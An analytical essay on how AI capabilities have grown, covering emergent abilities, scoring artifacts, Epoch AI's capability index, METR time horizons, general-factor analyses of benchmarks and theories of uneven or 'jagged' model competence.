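In competitive programming, weak general ability came before expert ability, as the shallow-first claim predicts for a single skill. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model without o1's training in reasoning, had a Codeforces rating of 808, at the 11th percentile. o1 reached the 89th percentile and o3 the 99.8th.

The order is different across many skills, because the models reached elite levels in mathematics and programming contests while still making mistakes that a careful person would avoid. GPT-6.1 Sol is only one point behind Astra on a broad index of model ability, yet Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) gives it a hallucination rate of 54% on a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 54% instead of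 admitting that it didn't know.

The problem is shrinking, since the rate was 60% for the model released a week earlier. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* also reports a factual error rate of 7.7% on a different test, which OpenAI deliberately made difficult. But people generally find it easier to say "I don't know" than to solve a research problem in number theory.

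The best model at mathematics isn't necessarily the best at programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software-engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

These models had some ability at a very wide range of tasks before they could solve Tier 4 problems. But they reached expert level in mathematics and programming while that range still had gaps, such as the quarter of paused minigames that Astra fails.

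## Language-model scores over time: smooth growth or steps

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Both look like leaps, but the score on one test can leap while models' overall ability grows steadily. People who argue about this often confuse three curves:

- **Prediction error against training compute** tracks how well models predict text as developers put more calculation into training them.
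- **Score on one task against scale** compares small and large models at a task such as three-digit addition.
- **Best available score against calendar time** tracks the strongest model at each date.

Prediction error gives the smoothest curve. Its usual measure, cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that regular curves for this loss span more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore estimate a large model's loss from small models, but the estimate doesn't show which tasks the large model can do.

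The forecast of smooth progress is about change over calendar time, which depends on developers' decisions as well as on scale. If a developer multiplies training compute by a hundred all at once, a skill that grows gradually with scale can still appear suddenly. An abrupt gain in one skill may also be hard to notice in an average of hundreds.

### Abilities that small models lack

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against scale, models do no better than guessing up to some size and then much better. Here are five of their examples:

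| Ability | Model family | Weights when it appeared | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Mathematical word problems, with written reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
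| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3's largest model did no better than chance on the last of these abilities, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had proposed, after about ten times as much training computation.

However, these graphs have wide gaps between model sizes. PaLM's improvement falls between a model with 62 billion weights and one with 540 billion, so a steep but continuous climb would look the same as a jump. The size at which an ability appears can also change. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions hurt those with 8 billion weights or fewer and helped only at 68 billion, but another team soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

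### Does the scoring rule create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer exactly matches the correct one, jump sharply even when the model's underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

Suppose an answer takes ten steps, the model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy on each step raised to the tenth power.

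| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

On a ten-step problem, raising accuracy on each step from 50% to 80% gets three more steps right on average, but few answers are fully correct. A further rise to 99% gets about two more steps right and makes fully correct answers eight times as common. If a developer halved the error rate on each step every year, starting from 20%, the share of fully correct answers would rise from 11% to 60% in two years, with no sudden change in the model.

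Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was falling in small models whose scores hadn't changed. But they doubted that scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, which don't require completing a chain of steps.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the reply on two such exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. It replaced right-or-wrong marking with two graded measures: the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors in all the probabilities. A model that gives each of four choices 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, while one that gives 70% to the correct choice and 10% to each of the others scores 0.12. All the measures began to improve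 only once the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain level.

So graded scoring doesn't remove every threshold. But a score that stays flat and then starts to climb has changed slope, not jumped. Since loss falls predictably with compute, a developer who knew the critical loss level could estimate when a model would reach it, but that level is hard to find in advance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes these abilities as hard to foresee by extrapolating from smaller models.

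Another reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that users need answers that are correct throughout, since a program with one wrong line in ten may not run at all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a measure should be judged by whether it reflects mastery of the task, as well as by its mathematical form. This is right for someone who relies on the answer unchecked, but nine good lines already save work for someone who can find and correct the bad one. For that person, usefulness rises more smoothly than the number of perfect answers. Accuracy on each step is also better for predicting future abilities.

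### Thresholds that remain

Some thresholds come from a model's architecture rather than from how its answers are scored. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Below that number, more training can't help. The result concerns one artificial task, though, and a model that writes out its working can spread a long calculation over many passes through the same layers.

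Abrupt changes can also happen during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden shifts in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, at the same point in training. The researchers interpret the shift as a real reorganisation of the model because none of these measures is a pass-or-fail score. They studied only small models, and a sudden change within one training run needn't produce a jump between the models that companies release.

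A graded measure can also start at zero for models that are useful for other tasks, because partial credit doesn't help if none of a model's ideas work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the research organisation METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very fast. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

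### How many steps make a smooth curve

Abrupt skills and smooth progress are compatible if the skills arrive at different times. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that language models learn this way. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) sets out their three hypotheses:

1. Networks learn separate skills, called quanta, that each reduce prediction error.
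2. They learn the most useful skills first.
3. The frequency with which text calls for a skill falls as a power law, so a few skills are very common and a great many are rare.

In a toy version of this, the *k*-th most common skill accounts for 1 ÷ (*k*(*k* + 1)) of all the moments that require a skill, which is 50% for the most common skill, 17% for the next and 8% for the third. The model loses one point at each moment that requires a skill it lacks. After it has learned the *n* most common skills, its average loss is exactly 1 ÷ (*n* + 1).

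| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Each skill goes from absent to perfect in one step, but learning the thousandth skill changes the total by only 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned divides the loss by ten. Single skills may therefore have thresholds even when the total changes smoothly. The examples Wei and colleagues collected are consistent with this, since the largest model in the table above used almost 30,000 times as much training computation as the smallest.

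The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills and tentatively found that the frequencies of those skills roughly follow the expected power law. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) finds a similar distribution of board positions in games such as Connect Four. However, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the hypothesis usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues, and that a rival "Domino" model does somewhat better.

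If the hypothesis is right, smooth progress is weak evidence for the shallow-first claim. Where each task needs one skill, a half-trained model, like System B, would be perfect at common tasks and useless at rare ones. Scores would rise together, as they do for System A, only if most tasks drew on many skills and gave credit for each. The order of learning would also depend on what is common in the training text, regardless of what the developers wanted the model to be useful for.

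### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For the calendar record, a single test won't do, because the best models soon reach full marks. Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, then chooses the values that best reproduce the observed scores:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

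The benchmarks can be placed on a single scale because the sets of models they cover overlap. Epoch AI (2025) says this allows comparisons between models whose training compute differs by a factor of 100,000. The units are arbitrary and are set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula shows how scores on one test can jump while ability rises steadily. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.4, a model whose ability is seven points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 6%, and a model seven points above it scores 94%. With ability rising at the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best score would go from 6% to 94% in one year. Scores on FrontierMath rose about that fast.

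Epoch AI published these values from data it collected on 1 September 2026:

| Release | Leading model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI fits one line to the leading models that answer directly and another to the leading reasoning models, which began with o1-mini and o1-preview. The direct-answer models improved by 6 points a year and the reasoning models by 14. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated that progress became 90% faster. Both analyses find a clear acceleration, but its date and size depend on the method.

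o1-mini came closest to a jump, scoring 6.6 points more than the best model twelve weeks earlier. By the AI Impacts formula, that is a discontinuity of about 0.9 years at 6 points a year, or two years at the slower rate of about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the newer rate of 14 points a year, no later record was a jump of more than about two months, which is within the uncertainty of the scores.

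The index contains no discontinuity by the ten-year standard, but that standard is too coarse for such a short record. If OpenAI had released a model as good as Claude Fable 5 the day after GPT-4, the 36-point gain would have equaled six years of progress at 6 points a year, and it still would not have counted as a discontinuity.

The change in slope mattered more than any jump. Extending Epoch AI's older trend line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but the actual best was 162.5. A forecaster who trusted the older line would have been off by almost three years, even though no single release was much of a break. Extending Epoch AI's newer line to mid-November 2026 gives a forecast of about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174.

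### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in a unit that is easier to picture. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks and has models try the same tasks. It then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, or 80%. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains that the estimate comes from an S-shaped curve fitted to the success rates. One way of writing such a curve is:

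Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks, which implies that *b* is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would have a 94% chance of success on a five-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one, and its 99% horizon would be half a minute.

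Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and does not show whether a model is reliable. This is a fair criticism of how people read the chart, but it applies less to the trend, because METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

METR (2026) recalculated the horizons in January using more tasks. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Marcus gives 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours for the same model's 80% horizon.

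Estimates of the pace have also changed:

| Source | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first estimate | 2019 to early 2025 | Doubling every 7 months |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | Doubling every 185 days |
| Greenblatt | 2025, to August | Doubling every 135 days |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Recent models, as of early 2026 | About tenfold a year, or doubling every 110 days |
| Newsroom America | The chart before November 2026 | Doubling every 4 months |

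Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought much larger training runs might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours, and he concluded that progress had sped up without any very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons* expects the faster pace to end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest of the budget.

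The ECI is roughly consistent with the faster pace. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months.

Two reanalyses test how much of this comes from the measurement method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The check couldn't rule out that METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

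Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of that easier range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the choice of unit. The unit probably doesn't explain all of it, because growth in the ECI, which isn't scaled by human times, also sped up that year.

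### When models outgrow the test

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so Lee reports an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for it.

The range of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 was a jump. GPT-5.2 had reached a time horizon of about 6 hours two months earlier, and the horizon had been doubling about every four months. At 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 was two months ahead of that trend. At 5 hours it would be three months behind, and at 66 hours a year ahead.

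*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest results. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

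Another METR investigation shows that people can easily mistake a change of slope for a jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at released models could see a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The steeper slope fits better when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

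Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to catching up with its competitors. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only slightly faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year.

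### What one number leaves out

Like any average, the ECI can help show whether progress was smooth, but not whether breadth came before depth. Epoch AI's formula gives each model a single ability score, so if a model does unusually well on one benchmark and unusually badly on another, both differences count as error.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that an average can combine very different success rates within one field. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. But the rate varied by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have assigned different tasks as the agents improved.

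Agents succeed at these everyday tasks far less often than the benchmarks suggest. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for badly specified requests. The ECI would predict a horizon 33 times as long. Part of the difference may come from whose speed is used to measure task length, since METR times generally skilled programmers and a specialist who knows the project can be much faster.

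Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

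## Why one model is expert at some tasks and poor at others

Unlike Epoch AI's index, *A Definition of AGI* reports the separate scores that make up its total. It divides human-level intelligence into ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results.

### GPT-5, ability by ability

Each ability is worth ten points, and full marks represent the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. People find many of the tasks easy, such as recalling what they discussed with someone yesterday or telling which of two musical notes is higher.

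| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

If three points count as modest ability and nine as expert ability, GPT-4 had at least modest ability in five of the ten areas and expert ability in none. GPT-5 had at least modest ability in nine areas and expert ability in three. The difference between GPT-5's breadth at the two levels is close to what the shallow-first claim predicts.

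The picture changes inside the ten areas. GPT-5's three points for speed came from full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic and nothing for the other seven tests, which include reaction time and moving a mouse. In hearing, it got full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgment. The framework has 47 such parts in all:

| Model | Parts with full marks | Parts with some marks | Parts with no marks |
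|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 5 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 8 | 18 |

Seventeen of the parts are worth one point each, so a model scored in whole points can only pass or fail them. Even among the other 30, GPT-5 got full marks on 16, some marks on eight and none on six. Whether a model looks shallow or uneven therefore depends on how finely someone divides the tasks. The later model got full marks on seven parts, including geometry and planning, where the earlier one got none. But the two models came out 29 months apart, and versions in between may have been mediocre at those parts.

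The scores depend on judgment, and *A Definition of AGI* accepts that different graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that breadth here means covering many areas and doesn't require success in unfamiliar conditions.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models have probably overcome at least one of its weaknesses. It scored zero on adaptation, which means working out a hidden rule from simple feedback, but newer models have mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which require a similar skill. GPT-5 also scored zero on avoiding made-up facts, and that weakness lasted longer. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis (2026) had ever recorded on its knowledge test, but it still did worse than the leading models on hallucination.

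### Does one general ability explain the scores?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Researchers measure how far this goes with methods from human intelligence testing. They look for one weighted sum of the test scores, called the first component or general factor, that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, it captures this share of the variance:

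(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

With five unrelated tests, the share is still 20%. With a correlation of 0.71 between them, it is 77%.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, contest mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40% to 60% in typical tests of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%. An older study by Ilić and Gignac found 66%, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The percentages aren't exactly comparable, because some of the studies used factor analysis, which separates what the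 tests have in common from what is specific to each (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025).

These figures could arise even if models had no single underlying ability. Among schoolchildren of all ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Likewise, later models tend to be trained with more computing power and data, so they would be better at everything even if their skills were unrelated. To remove this trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below it. The general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%.

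Removing the date still leaves other influences that models share, such as size. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the small one will usually be worse at most things. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Burnell and colleagues found a comprehension factor that correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. Some of the remaining 77% probably reflects size.

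The rest of the variance also has some structure. Krakauer's second component, which explains about 7% of the variance, separates models that are relatively good at school arithmetic and short programs from those that are relatively good at contest mathematics and graduate science. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* finds up to three components stronger than chance would produce.

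Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations between tests turn negative once he subtracts the general factor, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of underlying specialised abilities, but the subtraction itself produces most of the effect. A model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others, so the correlations between five equally weighted tests have to average about −1 ÷ 4, or −0.25. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Contest mathematics and graduate science still had a correlation of 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate science had one of −0.80.

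He argues that the general factor is weakening as models diversify. On four of the tests, its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released since September 2024. But the later group has only four models, and leading models had nearly reached full marks on some of the tests. When every model scores around 90%, small chance differences determine their ranking, so correlations fall even if nothing else has changed.

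A strong general factor can also exist when each model's abilities are very uneven. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on mathematics and 2, 4 and 6 on live video games. The two tests correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation, yet every model scores far higher on mathematics. A test on which all models score zero, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did on storing memories, has to be left out of the analysis. The choice of tests also matters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

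### Where the training effort goes

Limited training might produce uneven models because some skills get more of the training than others. Shu and Wei (2026) develop this idea into a mathematical theory in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, but leave the theory for others to test.

Each step of training changes the model's weights. Shu and Wei calculate how strongly that change affects each skill, as a share of its effect on all skills. The shares add up to 1, so with a fixed amount of training, a larger share for one skill leaves less for the others. Training has little effect on skills that hardly affect the quantity the algorithm improves, however useful they might be to a customer. It mostly improves the skills that the data and the reward make easy to improve.

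The more that training in one skill improves others, the more even a model's abilities will be. Suppose a model gets 90 units of training in mathematics and 10 in planning, and each unit raises the skill it trains by one point. Mathematics gains 90 points and planning gains 10. If each unit also raises the other skill by half a point, the gains become 95 and 55, and the gap shrinks from 80 points to 40.

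Experiments on real models have found that training on one skill can greatly improve another or make it worse. One small model became much better at mathematics after practising chat, while another model lost most of its skill at finding items on a screen after specialising in science and mathematics. Shu and Wei's main result doesn't cover the second case, because it assumes that training doesn't make any of the relevant skills worse.

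These explanations predict that a model whose early training concentrates on a few skills will end up more uneven, that a larger model with the same narrow objective will stay uneven, and that explicitly rewarding a neglected skill will restart progress on it. If the last prediction is right, developers can close many gaps by rewarding the neglected skills during training.

More training of the usual kind probably wouldn't enable GPT-5 to store new memories, because the model's weights stop changing when training ends. *A Definition of AGI* suggests adding a module that keeps adjusting the weights as the model gains experience. The inability to store memories therefore looks more like a missing component than a neglected skill, as we would expect if the threshold view were right.

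### Holes between well-covered tasks

Neglect can explain why a model is poor at a whole kind of task, but models also answer one question correctly and then fail at another that looks almost the same. The economist Joshua Gans has a theory of these local failures. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answers at scattered points and fills in the gaps by drawing straight lines between them. If a task is at distance *a* from the known point on one side and *b* from the known point on the other, the expected squared error is:

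*a* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. The worst error in a gap of length 2 is 0.5, and in a gap of length 8 it is 2.

Long gaps also affect users more often than you would expect from their number. Gans compares the model to a bridge on pylons, with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length. Weighted by distance, the average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A test that counted each span once would therefore overstate the bridge's safety.

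Larger models trained on more data have more known points. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance people cross. Gans concludes that scale makes a model more reliable on average but no less uneven in relative terms.

The absolute change can be large. Someone who can trust only spans of up to 6 metres could use 20% of the bridge before the doubling and can use all of it afterwards. A steady increase in coverage can therefore make a tool dependable quite suddenly, even if it stays as jagged as before.

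The theory assumes that known points are scattered at random. But developers choose much of their training data and can aim it at gaps they have noticed, so the gaps in real models may be less random and follow the developers' priorities.

### A small network that learned only what it needed

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) investigates this question using networks with about 40,000 weights and a game simple enough to calculate every correct answer. In each round, the network receives four numbers, each in one of five boxes. A high total in the first box turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds that the first box's total will be low, middling or high in the next round, and the network has to predict those odds. To do this, it must use the first box's total and remember whether the switch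 was on, but it can ignore the other four boxes.

After training, Tsiokos used a simple statistical reader to see which totals he could recover from the network's internal activity:

| Box | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First box (needed) | 26–37% | 97–98% |
| Other four boxes (not needed) | 24–37% | 5–10% |

In another version of the game, the prediction could depend on any of the boxes, and all five totals became readable 88% to 95% of the time. The two games also differ in other ways, but the results fit the causal claim, since the networks mainly developed what their training target required.

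Yet they were unreliable even at the part they needed. Their average error was tiny, but on sequences that Tsiokos built to find failures, the worst predictions were as wrong as if the network had the switch in the wrong position. In a related experiment, at least 88% of the misread rounds in each training run had a first total close to the boundary between two categories, compared with fewer than 4% of all possible rounds.

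Some networks also learned to report the totals but made poor use of them. Feeding a network's own reported totals into its predictions cut misreadings in three training runs from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. Skills were also easy to damage. Tsiokos took a network that added up the boxes perfectly and trained it only on the prediction. After one update, it was right in 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases in the three runs.

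So a network can contain the right information and still fail because that information doesn't reach its answer or because later training destroys it. Neither Shu and Wei's theory nor Gans's explains much about such failures. But Tsiokos couldn't explain 19 of the 42 failing sequences he examined closely, and he doesn't claim that large language models work the same way.

### Is progress piecemeal?

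The AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks developers now fill gaps in large models' abilities largely by hand. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he argues that training on the public web made these models much broader than earlier AI, but that developers have used nearly all of it. To improve a model at a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare, they now have to find or generate data, clean it and rewrite it. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng expects this work to take many more years but to keep producing rapid progress.

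Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at whatever they have the chance to practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments. He says one of its engineers spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure that someone noticed in a leading model.

Reed thinks most kinds of work lack the data for such practice. The web is full of descriptions and advice, but it has few step-by-step records of someone running a company or negotiating a treaty. Software is an exception because the code is the work. He argues that simulations can't supply the missing data when success depends on customers' preferences, which nobody knows until the customers choose. He therefore expects automated AI research to produce systems that excel on the laboratory's own tests but disappoint outside the laboratory, until companies use them widely enough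 to collect better data.

The weak chess of general-purpose models partly supports Reed, since a small network that practised only chess was far stronger. But the web has plenty of recorded chess games as well as advice, so records of people doing a task aren't enough to make a model good at it unless developers train on them heavily. The *Minecraft* win by Gemini 4 Argon's agents is harder to explain by practice, and so are the high scores on ARC-AGI-3, unless those models had trained on similar puzzles. Reed calls his claim about missing data partly a guess.

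The opposing view is that broad pretraining gives a model a common base, and that strengthening that base improves every ability built on it. According to Reed, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends this view by comparing reinforcement learning to pretraining at the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Models then learned to do many things without separate training for each, and reinforcement learning on enough different tasks might have the same effect.

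The general factor fits the idea of a common base, but it also fits Reed's account. A company that builds a hundred practice environments a year will release models that improve at a hundred things together. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare skills that developers deliberately trained with skills they did not, and companies rarely disclose which skills they trained.

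Ng's account combines elements of both, since pretraining supplies a broad but weak base and developers then deepen it one area at a time.

### Should developers aim for generality?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that generality is the wrong goal for AI and that even humans aren't general. People are good at learning the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, plays poorly compared with a computer. With limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should outperform one that divides its effort among many, so Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the best AI for folding proteins will also be the best at folding laundry.

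The proposed alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Its proponents would judge it by how quickly it learns.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reject the claim that humans lack general intelligence. They say people who make it confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

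The answer is correct, but hardly anyone cares about most possible problems. Useful tasks often share a need for language, arithmetic or object recognition, so one system may be able to learn many of them with little loss of performance. One merged model nearly matched its five specialists, although Gato usually did worse than the specialists it had copied. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that one model could do about as well as specialists, since they accept that it can route different tasks to different specialised parts of itself.

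They object to testing fixed skills because the list of possible skills is endless, but their own measure, how fast a system learns, still requires someone to choose what it should learn. The result would also depend on what the system already knew.

If developers selected systems for fast learning, each copy could become expert at one job without ever being passable at the others. The main premise behind the forecast of broad, shallow ability would then no longer hold.

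### Tasks that need every skill at once

Uneven skills can also make progress abrupt. AI Impacts considers an argument that extends its self-driving car example to AGI. On this argument, by the time a system is good enough at every skill a job requires, it will be far better than people at most of them. Performance on those skills may therefore jump when the system takes over the job.

How abrupt this would be depends on how many skills a task needs. Suppose there are ten skills, and AI reaches human level at one more each year. If every combination of skills is equally common, AI can do this share of tasks alone:

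| Skills at human level | Each task needs one skill | Each task needs three skills | Each task needs all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 29% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose AI reaches human level at one new skill out of ten each year. If each task needs only one skill, AI takes over a tenth of the tasks every year. If each task needs all ten, AI can't do any of them alone until the tenth year, when it can do them all. By then it has had nine years to go beyond human level at the first skill it learned.

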